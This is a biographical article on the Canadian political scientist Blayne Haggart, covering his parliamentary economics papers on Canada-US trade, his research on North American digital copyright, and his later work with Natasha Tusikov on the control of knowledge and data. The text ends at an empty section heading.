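# Blayne Haggart's career, from Library of Parliament economist to Brock University and CIGI

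## What did Blayne Haggart do before he became an academic?

Before he became an academic, Blayne Haggart was a reporter, an editor and an economist on the non-partisan research staff of Canada's Parliament, according to his Brock University faculty page. He is now a Canadian political scientist who studies who owns knowledge, who may use it and who sets the terms, in areas from copyright to data and artificial intelligence. He is a professor and department chair at Brock University in St. Catharines, Ontario, and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario.

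Haggart's field is political economy, the study of how political power and economic activity shape each other. International political economy (IPE) is the branch of political science that studies power in trade, finance, production and knowledge across borders. An economist studying a trade agreement usually wants to know whether it raises incomes, while an IPE scholar also wants to know who wrote the terms and which country can ignore them without much harm to itself.

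### Education and journalism

Haggart started in the journalism program at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1991. He switched to economics and political science, with a short spell in engineering, according to *Understanding the Copyfight*, Carleton's notice for a talk he later gave there. He earned his BA in 1996, then a master's in economics from the University of Toronto in 1997. He earned a second master's, in international affairs, from Carleton's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs in 2005, well after he had begun writing for Parliament. He later earned his doctorate at Carleton.

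Haggart worked as a journalist for *Catholic New Times*, a newspaper with a social justice focus. The published biographies contain few details about this part of his life and no dates. *Blayne Haggart*, a profile on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, adds only that he spent "several years" in journalism and parliamentary research before he came to Brock.

### An economist for Parliament

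The Library of Parliament employs researchers who work only for senators, members of the House of Commons and their committees. In 2001 this staff was called the Parliamentary Research Branch, and it later became the Parliamentary Information and Research Service. Its research officers wrote reports and background papers on whatever Parliament might need, and members could also consult them in person. The library's *Publications available for viewing*, a list of papers from 1998 to 2003, includes papers on child support guidelines, stem cell research and Australian law on whistleblowers. Some papers were written quickly, and one on the economic consequences of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is dated 17 September.

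The branch offered all this "without partisan bias", and the renamed service kept the phrase, which also appears at the front of a paper by two of its staff, Berg and Schmitz (2006). Government and opposition members would read the same paper, so it could not take a party's side, and contested opinions had to be attributed to whoever held them. In his main paper, Haggart repeatedly attributes such opinions to critics or named economists.

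He worked in the Economics Division and served several committees, including Finance and Foreign Affairs and International Trade. His name is on papers from April 2001 and a committee report from June 2005, but the biographies don't give the dates he started or left.

### The 2001 paper on Canada and the United States

The fullest example of his parliamentary writing is *Canada and the United States* (Haggart, 2001), a background paper on Canada's most important economic relationship. It surveys trade and investment between the two countries after a decade of free trade. Haggart completed it on 2 April 2001 and revised it on 28 August.

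The debate over free trade centred on two agreements. The Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement (FTA) took effect in 1989 and phased out most tariffs between the two countries by 1998. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) extended free trade to Mexico in 1994 and lasted until a successor, known in Canada as CUSMA, replaced it in 2020. Canadians had been arguing about free trade since long before either agreement, and had fought three elections over it, in 1891, 1911 and 1988.

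Haggart reported that Canada sent 86% of its merchandise exports to the United States in 2000. Those exports equalled about 33% of gross domestic product (GDP), up from under 20% in 1989. In 1988 the provinces had sold more goods to one another ($133 billion) than to the United States ($101 billion). By 1998 exports to the United States had reached $252 billion, while trade between provinces had grown only to $177 billion. In Ontario, the extreme case, exports to the United States equalled 40% of GDP in 1998, double the 1989 share.

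Export-to-GDP ratios somewhat overstate dependence because exports count the full price of a car, including imported parts, while GDP counts only the value added in Canada. This matters here because so much of the trade was in cars and parts moving between plants of the same companies. Haggart quoted an estimate that 70% of Canada's trade was not at arm's length, with 40% taking place within firms and another 30% coming from licensing and other ties between companies.

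Between the two versions, Haggart changed his assessment of how much of the boom free trade had caused. In April he wrote that the agreements had had "a strong impact on trade levels and productivity", though he also warned that one deal's effect is hard to isolate. By August he was calling the size of the effect "a matter of some debate". He had added a study by economists at Industry Canada, a federal department, which allowed for the growth of the American economy and for the exchange rate. They found that free trade contributed only 9% to the growth of exports to the United States in the 1990s, and they attributed most of the growth to the weak Canadian dollar. John McCallum, an economist at the Royal Bank, had attributed about a quarter of the increase in two-way trade directly to lower tariffs. The first estimate covers only exports and the second covers trade in both directions, but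 both leave most of the boom to other causes. Canada's share of the American import market had also barely moved, from 18.7% in 1991 to 18.9% in 2000, so Canadian exports to the United States grew mainly because Americans were importing far more overall.

The promised gains at home were harder to find. The economist Daniel Trefler told a Commons committee that industries that lost tariff protection gained about half a percentage point a year in productivity growth. Canadian productivity as a whole still fell further behind the American level. Over the decade, real disposable income per person fell 5% in Canada and rose 12% in the United States. Canada also lost more than 15% of its manufacturing jobs between 1989 and 1992. Haggart did not blame free trade for this. Many economists blamed the recession of the early 1990s, and the Nobel laureate Robert Mundell blamed the Bank of Canada for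 keeping interest rates high in pursuit of zero inflation. Haggart ended his discussion of jobs with McCallum's view that nobody knew whether the FTA had raised or lowered total employment.

#### Overdependence

Haggart warned that an American recession would hit Canada particularly hard because Canada sold nearly all its exports to the United States. He also said that Canada "is not a global trader", since its experience of globalization was mostly with the United States. Companies that stayed with the American market might be missing faster growth elsewhere.

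He still wrote that selling to the rich American market "only makes sense", and a Commons subcommittee had heard that many firms learned to export there before trying Europe or Japan. He also thought trade with the United States was so large that diversification was very unlikely to make a substantial dent in it in the foreseeable future, so he offered no remedy large enough for the vulnerability he described.

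#### Lawsuits under Chapter 11

NAFTA's Chapter 11 allowed an investor from one member country to sue the government of another. It barred governments from holding foreign investors to stricter rules than domestic firms, and it entitled investors to compensation if a government expropriated their property. The drafters were thinking mainly of Canadian and American investments in Mexico. Haggart called it ironic that they had not foreseen that companies would use the chapter against Canada.

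Ethyl Corporation challenged Canadian restrictions on trade in MMT, a gasoline additive with a suspected link to nervous disorders, and the government settled out of court in 1998. Two days after the announcement S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, gave notice of a claim over Canada's ban on exporting PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals. A tribunal found for the company in November 2000. Three more claims were pending when Haggart wrote:

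- Sun Belt Water wanted US$220 million over British Columbia's ban on water exports.
- United Parcel Services wanted US$156 million over federal support for Canada Post.
- Pope and Talbot, a forest products company, wanted US$30 million over the softwood lumber agreement.

Critics feared that governments would stop regulating because of what it could cost them. Haggart took this concern seriously, and wrote that certain corporations seemed to have turned a defence for investors into "an aggressive tool". But he also told members that the chapter did not prevent genuine health and environmental rules, and that one environmental case between American and Mexican parties had been dismissed as frivolous. His reservation was that the tribunals could consider only a narrow range of concerns.

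In April, Haggart wrote that Canada's attempt to narrow the chapter had been stalled by Mexico, which wanted to keep a rule that reassured foreign investors. In July the three governments agreed to clarify and narrow the clause, and the August revision reports that agreement instead of the deadlock.

#### Sovereignty and the border

Behind the trade figures was the older question of whether a country can merge its economy with a much larger neighbour's and still govern itself. In 1891 the Conservatives won an election after campaigning against free trade with the United States, which they called a first step to annexation. Haggart took up a version of this fear from Thomas Courchene, a Queen's University economist who saw Canada turning into a row of regional economies, each tied to the American states south of it. If Ontario's economy depended more on Michigan than on Manitoba, Ontarians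 might become less willing to pay for transfers to poorer provinces.

Haggart countered with evidence that the border still mattered a great deal. Canadians traded with one another far more than size and distance would predict. The Benelux countries, closely tied to Germany, had kept more extensive social programs than their big neighbour. Trade could also make Canada stronger if it made Canadians richer. He left open how far integration would force Canadian policy to converge with American policy, but he expected the most pressure on taxes on capital and well-educated workers, since both can move.

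In June 2001 the American ambassador, Paul Cellucci, suggested a "NAFTA-plus" arrangement to ease the movement of goods and people. Haggart added the proposal to his August text, along with its possible drawbacks. A common perimeter could require Canada to match American immigration and refugee policy, and an open border could bring the two countries' laws on guns and drugs into conflict.

He also added several pages on currency union. He wrote that adopting the American dollar would hand monetary policy to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and give up the revenue a government earns by issuing its own money. The evidence that a shared currency increases trade came largely from very small or developing countries, so its relevance to Canada was uncertain. Using the euro as his example, he then made his own argument that governments generally create currencies to meet political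 needs as much as economic ones. He made this argument, more typical of a political economist than an economist, years before his doctorate.

#### Culture

Americans tended to see magazines and films as entertainment that should be left to the market, while Canadian governments saw them as expressions of national identity and wanted to protect them. NAFTA exempted cultural industries, but the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did not, so the United States used the WTO to challenge Canada's ban on "split-run" magazines, which are foreign titles that sell Canadian advertising in an edition with little Canadian content. The United States won because the WTO treated magazines as goods, not services.

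Haggart had mixed views on protection. He pointed out that Canadian cultural exports to the United States were small but growing, and that more competition, from any source, could give Canadian artists more outlets.

#### "Tranquil", for the moment

Haggart reported that "tranquil" was the most common word for relations between the two countries, and he used it himself in his conclusion. The softwood lumber dispute had flared up again that spring, but very few quarrels had needed formal settlement. He credited this partly to the trade agreements and partly to a decade of American growth, because governments find it easier to overlook irritants in good times. He wrote that protectionism "always" comes back in a downturn, and that free trade with the United States had yet to go through a bad one.

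The political ties were also weakening. Washington had long treated Canada as a special case, which Haggart attributed to leaders who had shared the Depression and the Second World War, to the Cold War alliance, and to the concentration of American power in the Northeast, near Canada. That generation was leaving, power was moving south and west, and President George W. Bush, a former governor of Texas, was likely to look first to Mexico. As an example of what this could mean, Haggart cited new American arms-export rules that threatened Canadian defence firms' access to contracts worth $5 billion a year. The firms escaped the rules only after last-minute lobbying. He also cited a 1996 border regulation aimed at illegal immigration from Mexico, which at first contained no exemption for Canada.

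He therefore called for "continued vigilance". His concrete advice was only that Canada should keep Congress and the individual states well informed about its interests and explain why its border was different from Mexico's. He finished the revision two weeks before the attacks of 11 September.

### Other work under his name

Haggart (2001) also wrote a legislative summary of Bill C-22, the Income Tax Amendments Act, 2000. Legislative summaries explain government bills to members in plain language and have no legal force. This one was an exception, because the Library did not normally prepare them for tax measures, according to a note by the Library of Parliament (2000). Haggart dated the summary 18 April 2001 and revised it in September, after the bill had become law.

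The bill carried out a five-year plan of tax cuts. It lowered personal income tax rates at every level, abolished a 5% surtax and cut the taxable share of capital gains in two steps from three-quarters to one-half. Other clauses dealt with trusts and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. Haggart sorted the measures under 40 headings and drew on the Department of Finance's summary, adding almost no commentary. One measure, connected to the magazine dispute, followed a 1999 agreement with the United States. It let advertisers deduct the full cost of advertisements in periodicals with at least 80% original editorial content and half the cost in others, regardless of who owned the periodical.

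Four years later, the Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade listed Haggart among the staff for its study *Elements of an Emerging Markets Strategy for Canada* (2005). Its subcommittee on trade had examined how Canada should deal with countries such as China, whose manufacturers could make many goods at a fraction of Canadian costs. Haggart had written about a related problem in 2001, that firms absorbed in the American market might miss faster-growing ones. He served the subcommittee with two other researchers, Peter Berg and Michael Holden. The conclusions were those of the members of Parliament, and the staff list does not show which parts, if any, Haggart drafted.

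## What did his doctorate and Copyfight find about who sets copyright law?

Haggart found that domestic politics largely decides copyright law in Canada, Mexico and the United States, and that American pressure on the other two matters less than most observers assume. In 2001 he had left open how far economic integration would force Canadian policy to converge with American policy, and his doctorate took up that question for copyright law. Copyright gives the owners of books, songs, films and software control over who may copy them. Stronger copyright abroad had been central to American trade policy since the mid-1980s.

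His 2011 dissertation at Carleton was *North American Digital Copyright, Regional Governance and the Potential for Variation*. He had outlined the argument in a 2010 book chapter with the same title, and later turned the research into a book, *Copyfight* (Haggart, 2014), for the University of Toronto Press.

Haggart set out to explain why Canada, Mexico and the United States had responded so differently to the same two copyright treaties. On 20 December 1996 the three countries joined more than sixty others in adopting the treaties at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The treaties extended copyright to digital works, and the United States wanted its neighbours to implement them the American way. By mid-2010 the United States had a strict law, Canada had drafted three bills and passed none, and Mexico had hardly started.

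### Digital locks

The most disputed part of these WIPO Internet treaties concerns digital locks, which lawyers call technological protection measures. A digital lock is technology that restricts access to a digital work or copying of it. The lock on an Amazon ebook, for instance, ties it to the Kindle device or app. Locks are often easy to break, so copyright owners wanted laws against breaking them.

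A legislature can protect digital locks in two ways. The "minimalist" version makes it illegal to break a lock only when the purpose is to infringe copyright. The "maximalist" version protects the lock itself and bans the trade in tools that break locks. Haggart's example is a scholar who wants to copy a paragraph from a password-protected PDF, which copyright law allows her to do. A minimalist law would let her crack the password, but a maximalist law could leave her with no legal way to get the software she needs. Haggart thought the maximalist version could in effect privatize copyright law, because whoever controlled the lock would set the terms of use.

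The treaties permit either version. They require only "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies", and this wording is vague because the United States failed to win stricter terms. In 1995 a Clinton administration task force recommended strict rules on digital locks, but Congress resisted. Officials then took the proposal to WIPO so that they could return to Congress with an international obligation. Developing countries and American electronics makers objected to an outright ban on tools for breaking locks, and the negotiators settled for looser wording. In *Two Comparative Perspectives on Copyright's Past and Future in the Digital Age*, a long review of *Copyfight* and another book, Armstrong (2016) thinks Haggart still understated the importance of the treaties, since they ended the resistance in Congress.

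### Historical institutionalism

Haggart used historical institutionalism, which explains policy by how existing rules and organisations constrain later choices. Copyright itself counts as an institution under this approach. The central idea is path dependence, which means that a small early decision can have large later effects because some groups gain from the arrangement, defend it and keep others out. People can still change the rules, but they have to work through the existing ones.

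Haggart preferred historical institutionalism to the main theories of regional integration, which scholars had built to explain western Europe and its strong common institutions. North America has one dominant country and almost no common institutions. In *North American Digital Copyright, Regional Governance, and the Persistence of Variation*, an article drawn from his dissertation, he acknowledged a complaint that historical institutionalism is biased towards finding differences between countries. He considered this an advantage because it set a high bar for anyone claiming that a North American system of government was emerging. This is a reasonable safeguard against finding too much integration, but it does less to protect against error in his own conclusion that national differences persist.

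The research followed the treaties from their negotiation to their implementation in a copyright superpower, a small developed country and a developing country. Haggart interviewed more than fifty officials, experts, and representatives of business and civil society. During fieldwork in Mexico, Haggart (2009) blogged about a new coalition of Mexican groups seeking stronger copyright protection. He took the coalition as a reminder that copyright law "is made and shaped domestically, not just internationally", and that American companies were not the only ones asking for stronger protection.

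### Three countries, three outcomes

Since the early 1900s, Congress has let the affected industries bargain over copyright and then enacted the result. In this process, Haggart wrote, "every invited guest does better than the wallflowers". The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 followed this pattern. Film and music companies got a ban on tools for breaking digital locks, and telecommunications companies got protection from liability for their customers' infringements. Libraries and other critics got narrow exceptions and a review every three years to consider new ones. Haggart concluded that the law was almost entirely a product of American domestic politics.

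He was too reassuring about its effects, though. In *Copyfight* he wrote that American courts generally require some link between breaking a lock and infringing copyright. Armstrong, a law professor, points out that most appeals courts that had considered the question had not accepted that reading.

In Canada two departments shared responsibility for copyright. Canadian Heritage generally represented artists and the recording industry, while Industry Canada represented consumers and technology companies. When they disagreed, the Prime Minister's Office could decide. A Liberal government introduced a minimalist bill in 2005, which died when an election was called. Stephen Harper's Conservatives introduced a maximalist bill in June 2008, which died when another election was called that September. In 2010 they put the same digital lock rules into a third bill.

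Haggart's best evidence on the change of direction came from Michele Austin, who had been chief of staff to the industry minister Maxime Bernier. She told him that she and Bernier had asked for a milder version of the American law. She recalled the Prime Minister's Office answering, "We don't care what you do, as long as the US is satisfied." Haggart read this as evidence against American control, because the Liberals had faced the same treaties and pressure and had written a bill that did not satisfy Washington.

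Mexico's copyright law had already changed once under American pressure. It had traditionally protected authors' moral rights, such as the right not to have a work falsely attributed. To meet its NAFTA obligations, Mexico overhauled the law in 1997 and gave more weight to the economic rights of publishers and distributors. The new law protected digital locks only on computer software, and violations carried prison terms of three to ten years.

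Haggart argued that Mexico then stopped because the copyright industries worried more about bootleg CDs, DVDs and books, which were on sale everywhere, than about the internet. Only about 9.8% of Mexican households had broadband in 2008. He expected Mexico to adopt American-style rules by 2015, since the copyright office and the industries were sympathetic and almost nobody was organised against the rules. Armstrong finds Haggart's explanation for the delay too weak. Mexico had recently adopted the world's longest copyright term, the author's life plus 100 years, so it is hard to attribute its reluctance to protect digital locks to indifference.

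### How NAFTA limited American leverage

The trade figures suggest that Washington should have been able to dictate terms. In 2008 the United States bought 78% of Canada's exports and 80% of Mexico's, while it sent only 20% of its own exports to Canada and 12% to Mexico. Haggart argued that NAFTA had nevertheless weakened its hand:

1. From the mid-1980s the United States got other countries to strengthen their copyright laws mainly by offering access to its market or threatening to restrict it.
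2. It struck this bargain with Mexico in NAFTA, and Mexico rewrote its law.
3. Canada and Mexico then had guaranteed access. Washington could no longer offer it as a reward or withhold it as a punishment.
4. NAFTA had no routine procedure for updating its copyright rules, so demands about new technology had to go through some other channel.
5. That left diplomatic pressure, lobbying by entertainment companies, and an annual American review of other countries' laws, the Special 301 process, which Haggart called "largely toothless".

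Each country's own institutions therefore made the decision. Haggart called this "negative governance", meaning that NAFTA shaped copyright by leaving room for domestic politics to decide it.

Mexico's 2003 copyright reform supports Haggart's argument. It left out the rules on digital locks that American officials and companies had repeatedly requested, and instead favoured Mexican societies that collect royalties for artists. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which the United States began negotiating with a group of mostly like-minded countries in 2008, also supports his argument. Europe, Japan and Mexico refused its strictest proposals. According to Haggart, they did so because Washington could not credibly tie the treaty to market access.

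Haggart reported that in August 2007 the United States insisted it would not discuss border obstacles to Canadian exports unless Canada acted on copyright. He listed this among the possible reasons for the Prime Minister's Office's position. The episode fits badly with the rest of his account because it suggests that Washington still had something to bargain with, despite NAFTA's guarantees.

Haggart wanted to show that smaller countries in general can resist American demands, but Armstrong points out that both smaller countries Haggart studied had free trade agreements with the United States. A country without one might have much less room to resist. Armstrong adds that if a trade agreement protects a country from later pressure, its best strategy may be to accept American copyright demands now in exchange for a deal, which is the opposite of what most critics of strong copyright recommend.

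### The protest movements

Ordinary citizens played almost no part in copyright policy before the internet, when copying was mostly a commercial business. In *Fair Copyright for Canada* (Haggart, 2013), he studied one of the first campaigns to involve them. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, set up a Facebook page on 1 December 2007, shortly before the Conservatives planned to introduce their first copyright bill. The page had 11,000 members within a week and more than 41,000 by the following June. Supporters wrote to ministers and formed local chapters, and 40 to 60 people attended a Christmas open house held by Jim Prentice, Bernier's successor as industry minister.

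Haggart explained the campaign with two theories of social movements. Resource mobilization theory concerns the resources a movement has, and Facebook had greatly reduced the resources needed to find and organise supporters. Political process theory concerns whether the political system offers an opening, which it did in December 2007. The Conservatives had no majority, faced a difficult vote on the war in Afghanistan within months, and did not know how hard the opposition would fight. They delayed the bill for six months, so it had not passed when the September election call killed it.

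The campaign also got the government to hold public consultations in 2009. Of more than 8,300 submissions, 6,642 criticised stronger protection for digital locks, although one coalition had organised 5,025 form letters. Later bills gave users new rights, such as recording programs to watch later and copying music they owned to another device. But the strict lock rules survived, and a digital lock overrode those rights. Prentice's chief of staff, Jean-Sébastien Rioux, told Haggart that the protests had exposed a "communications problem". Once the opposition proved weak, the government had little reason to concede more. Haggart still thought the campaign had made users' rights a legitimate subject that the next reform would have to address.

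Activists in Mexico had fewer resources but won more, at least formally. Haggart described their campaign in Techdirt's *Mexican Activists' Stop-ACTA Victory* (2014), drawing on interviews for his book. In 2010 and 2011, about a dozen people with little money campaigned against ACTA and persuaded the Mexican Senate to reject it unanimously. Senator Francisco Javier Castellón Fonseca, who chaired a key committee, supported them. Mexican law requires the government to keep the Senate informed about economic treaty negotiations, so the activists could argue, even to senators from the president's party, that the secrecy of the talks insulted the Senate. They also argued that ACTA threatened constitutional guarantees such as free expression and access to information.

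Few Mexicans had broadband, but Haggart thought it mattered more that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign had convinced politicians that social media could sway votes. Haggart doubted, however, that such a loose network could last through a long policy fight.

The victory was also incomplete. Mexico's ambassador in Japan signed ACTA in July 2012, and activists called the signing an election-year ruse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico signs anti-piracy treaty, setting up battle with activists* (2012). Almost two years later, the government had still not submitted it for ratification.

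### Canada's 2012 act and Mexico's 2020 reform

The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and passed their copyright act in 2012, including the American-style lock rules that most of the public submissions had opposed. But the act differed from American law on the liability of internet providers. The American system requires a provider to take down material after a copyright owner complains, while the Canadian act requires it only to forward the complaint to the customer. Haggart saw the difference as evidence that Canada could still set its own policy. Armstrong replies that the process may have been independent, but that the substance of the lock rules is hard to call independent. Both points are fair. The United States got the lock rules it wanted because a Canadian prime minister wanted to please it, but it failed on provider liability, where Canadian entertainment companies and internet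 providers were both generally content with the local system.

Mexico did not meet Haggart's 2015 forecast. It made the change only after President Donald Trump threatened to withdraw from NAFTA and the three countries negotiated CUSMA to replace it. CUSMA required legal protection for digital locks on all kinds of works. Mexico added this to its copyright law in July 2020, the month the agreement took effect, along with an American-style takedown system. Canada secured an exception for its own system but agreed to extend copyright from 50 to 70 years after an author's death, which it had not done in 2012.

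Haggart's leverage argument would predict this result. Mexico held out for more than two decades while its access to the American market was secure, and gave way once that access was being renegotiated. The test is imperfect, since he had always thought that Mexican institutions leaned towards the American approach, and CUSMA may have determined only when Mexico gave way. But the episode does weaken his more hopeful claim that each government still controlled its own copyright policy, because that control depended partly on an agreement that the United States could threaten to leave.

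### Reviews of *Copyfight*

Armstrong calls *Copyfight* outstanding and praises Haggart for seeing that overly strong copyright can hold back new technology and the industries built on it, but he thinks the book needs a longer view of history. Haggart repeatedly stresses that governments chose the current rules and could choose differently. Armstrong reviewed the book alongside Peter Baldwin's *The Copyright Wars*, which covers three centuries, and concludes from Baldwin's book that earlier choices and philosophies narrow the options far more than Haggart allows.

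He also suspects that Haggart gave too much credit to changes in the debate. In Canada the public organised and the lock rules passed anyway, and in Mexico the government signed the treaty. Even the American protests of January 2012, when websites shut down for a day and Congress dropped two copyright bills, left no obvious new institution, which lasting change requires under Haggart's own theory.

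In *No Police To Call*, her review for Blacklock's Reporter, Holly Doan found the book an eloquent primer and its research fascinating, but she considered "users' rights" a misguided claim that sometimes served as cover for theft. Haggart had concentrated on owners who used the law to control too much, while Doan was concerned about owners who could not get it enforced. Her main example was a Calgary company that discovered federal agencies were giving away copies of its seismic maps.

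## What has he studied at Brock and CIGI, and with whom?

After his doctorate, Haggart widened his subject from copyright to the control of knowledge, including data, software and online speech. His main collaborator has been Natasha Tusikov, who teaches criminology at York University in Toronto.

He first went to RegNet, a school of the Australian National University that studies regulation, as a researcher. Tusikov also did her doctorate there. He started at Brock as an assistant professor and was an associate professor by November 2019. An article from 2025 still listed him at that rank, and Brock now lists him as professor and department chair. According to Duck of Minerva, he also teaches the politics of sport, particularly hockey and Australian Rules football.

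CIGI researches international policy on subjects such as technology, trade and security. Its senior fellows write for it and often hold posts elsewhere. Haggart was a senior fellow by 2023 and has written articles for CIGI's website on disinformation, online harms and China's role in climate policy. He is also a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs, a graduate school in Waterloo. His biographies give no start date for either fellowship.

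### Susan Strange and the knowledge structure

In *Copyfight*, Haggart had asked who gets to write the rules on copying. The same question arises with patents, personal data and social media posts, and he drew on the work of Susan Strange (1923–1998), a British founder of IPE, to study them together. Strange distinguished relational power, which one government uses to make another do something, from structural power, the ability to set the rules under which everyone else has to act. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. Her knowledge structure covers what people believe, what they accept as known, and the channels that carry ideas, which always admit some people and exclude others.

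In *Incorporating the Study of Knowledge into the IPE Mainstream*, Haggart (2017) described knowledge, especially knowledge that people buy and sell, as potentially "a key blind spot" in the study of the global economy. He applied Strange's framework to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, and asked in his subtitle when a trade agreement stops being one. The question is fair because a tariff cut lets more goods cross a border, while a stronger patent clause lets an owner stop other people from using something. In *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Haggart (2017) added that few non-specialists appreciated how far such rules were changing the exercise of power.

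Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, later offered some evidence of neglect. Randall Germain is a political scientist at Carleton who studies global finance. Their research assistant, Morgan McJannet, examined 884 articles from 2000 to 2019 that mentioned Strange, and found that most cited her only in passing. The exception was 2017, when five articles in Haggart's own special issue engaged with her work. But these findings measure interest in Strange, and a scholar can study knowledge without citing her. The topic was on the margins of IPE, but Susan Sell, a mentor of Haggart's, had published a book on the global politics of intellectual property in 2003.

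### How Haggart and Germain revise Strange

Strange gave her four structures equal weight, but Haggart and Germain privilege knowledge because they think it now runs through the other three. They also divide it into two parts. Knowledge-regulation is control over who may create, share and use knowledge, for example through patent law. Knowledge-legitimation is the power to decide what counts as valuable knowledge and who counts as an expert. For example, a city that asks a software company instead of its own planners how to design a neighbourhood now treats the company as the expert.

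Haggart and Germain propose that researchers find the bargains that set the rules in some area, identify everyone involved or excluded, work out whose interests won, and trace the effects on the other structures. Their example is finance. In the late twentieth century, governments set most of the international rules, in bodies such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and let banks take part at their discretion. Since then, companies such as PayPal, Meta and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance have written many of the rules for digital money, because governments have struggled to regulate it. They call this an "epochal change", although they concede that private money does not yet directly challenge central banks' authority over national currencies.

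The revision is partly a response to Carla Norrlöf, a political scientist who had objected that Strange offered no clear benchmarks for power and no convincing account of how the structures interact. Researchers can use the new steps to decide where to look, but the steps don't include a way to measure one actor's influence against another's. Haggart and Germain also describe their finance example as a roadmap rather than deep empirical research, so Norrlöf's objection still partly holds.

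### Tusikov and *The New Knowledge*

Tusikov came to the subject through enforcement. Her book *Chokepoints* (2016) is about how companies such as Google and PayPal privately regulate the internet by acting against sellers of counterfeit goods on behalf of brand owners, often without a court order. Her research on companies as regulators complemented Haggart's work on legislation.

Haggart and Tusikov (2023), in *The New Knowledge*, argue that control over knowledge has become a main source of economic and political power. Their central claim is that companies and governments, which once wanted knowledge as a means to other ends, now pursue control of it for its own sake. A participant at a clean technology conference in 2018 gave Haggart a good example. A company that makes soil sensors for tractors once made its money by selling them, but it can now earn more by almost giving them away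 and selling access to the data, either to the farmer or to a firm that pools data from many farms. The book is free to read online, and a Chinese translation came out in 2026.

Haggart and Tusikov call a society organised around this kind of control a knowledge-driven society. They use "information" to mean reality, whether or not anyone observes it, and "knowledge" to mean somebody's interpretation of part of it. A heartbeat is information, but a heart rate is knowledge because a person decided to measure it and chose how. Data is therefore never neutral, and they use the media scholar José van Dijck's term "dataism" for the opposite belief, that digital data can capture human behaviour objectively.

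They also hold that knowledge always has rules, so a society can only choose between sets of rules, each of which benefits different people. In the late 1980s, for example, Public Enemy and the Beastie Boys built albums out of many short samples of other people's songs. Under the copyright rules that later applied to sampling, the Beastie Boys would have lost an estimated US$19.8 million on one album. Hip-hop musicians kept working but turned to live instruments or to samples altered beyond recognition.

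The authors expect a knowledge-driven society to produce what they call an information-imperium state, meaning the mix of government bodies and companies that can set the rules for knowledge. It has two main economic strategies:

- Knowledge feudalism combines strong worldwide intellectual property rights with free movement of data across borders. It suits countries and companies that already own valuable knowledge.
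- Digital economic nationalism puts domestic development first and seeks more national control over data and intellectual property. Countries without much valuable knowledge tend to prefer it.

Both strategies treat knowledge as something to buy and sell, which Haggart and Tusikov think causes most of the harm they describe. They borrow an argument from the political economist Karl Polanyi, who called labour and land "fictitious commodities" because markets treat them as products although nobody made them for sale. He thought societies had to limit that treatment, as minimum wages do for labour. "Decommodification" would do something similar for knowledge by regulating it mainly for social benefit and the rights of the people it comes from.

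Van Dijck endorsed the book, but publishers choose their endorsers, and she had supplied one of its main ideas. Its definitions are open to dispute. Christopher May, an IPE scholar, treats information as data, the raw material from which people make knowledge. Haggart and Tusikov reply that someone must first decide what to record. They are right about that, but they define "information" as something nobody could own or sell, which is far from how most people use the word. Defenders of strong intellectual property would argue that exclusive rights pay for research that competitors could otherwise copy. Decommodification also requires somebody to judge which uses of knowledge benefit society.

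### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Haggart and Tusikov return throughout the book to Quayside, 12 acres of industrial land on Toronto's eastern waterfront. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, the public agency responsible for the area, chose Sidewalk Labs, a company created by Google, to plan a "smart" neighbourhood there. Two weeks later Haggart and Tusikov watched the first town hall meeting online. They heard about self-driving cars, heated sidewalks and robots that would carry garbage through tunnels, but much less about who would control the sensor data or own the intellectual property.

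Local activists and some technology entrepreneurs soon asked the same questions. One prominent opponent was Jim Balsillie, the former BlackBerry executive who founded CIGI. Haggart and Tusikov thank him in the book for his "support and insights". Waterfront Toronto's staff were experts in land development and had not expected a fight about data. Kristina Verner, one of its vice-presidents, told Haggart and Tusikov that she didn't think the agency was ready for "how fast the tsunami of everything hit us".

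Sidewalk Labs argued that its technology would help with housing costs, traffic and climate change. In 2019 it proposed an independent trust to approve data collection in public spaces, and it promised not to sell personal information. These commitments addressed privacy more than Haggart and Tusikov's broader concern about who would profit from the data and the technology.

The company withdrew in May 2020, citing the uncertainty of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov attribute the decision to changing priorities at Google and to the company's failure to secure land beyond the original 12 acres. They credit the activists with slowing the approval process. Quayside is therefore good evidence that questions about data can delay a large project, but weaker evidence that they can stop one. Waterfront Toronto later announced a very different plan, with 800 affordable apartments and a two-acre forest.

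### COVID Alert

Haggart had a related objection to COVID Alert, a phone app that the Canadian government launched in July 2020. It used Bluetooth to warn people that they had been near an infected user. Haggart objected that the government had started with a tool and fitted the public health problem to it. In a 2020 article that Brock University publicized, he called the app "a case of tech-driven bad policy design", and in a 2025 book chapter, "Letting the Solution Define the Problem", he classed it as a failed policy. Apple and Google had built the system the app ran on, so the episode also fits his argument that governments now treat technology companies as experts in fields such as health.

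The government argued that the app was voluntary, collected neither names nor locations, and supplemented human contact tracers. It had nearly three million users by early October 2020. But the app could warn people only if infected users reported their test results, so the number of users is weak evidence of whether it worked. Ottawa shut it down in 2022.

### The edited volumes

Haggart and Tusikov developed many of these ideas with other scholars at two workshops. The first led to *Information, Technology and Control in a Changing World* (2019; second edition 2026), which they edited with Kathryn Henne, a scholar of regulation. In one chapter, *A Strange Approach to Information, Network, Sharing, and Platform Societies*, Bannerman and Orasch (2019) compared leading theorists of the digital economy. They found that theorists who considered several kinds of power, as Strange had, judged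 its effects more accurately than those who concentrated on the technology. In another chapter, Dwayne Winseck (2019) argued that American control over the internet is more complicated than commonly thought. His chapter is a useful check on Haggart and Germain's expectation that the United States will remain central to whatever order comes next.

In 2018 and 2019 Haggart and Tusikov were fellows at a research centre of the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. Jan Aart Scholte, a scholar of globalization, had recruited them to work on internet governance. The three edited *Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021), which examines governments' growing role online, with chapters on China, Russia, the European Union and Brazil.

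### The "impossibility theorem"

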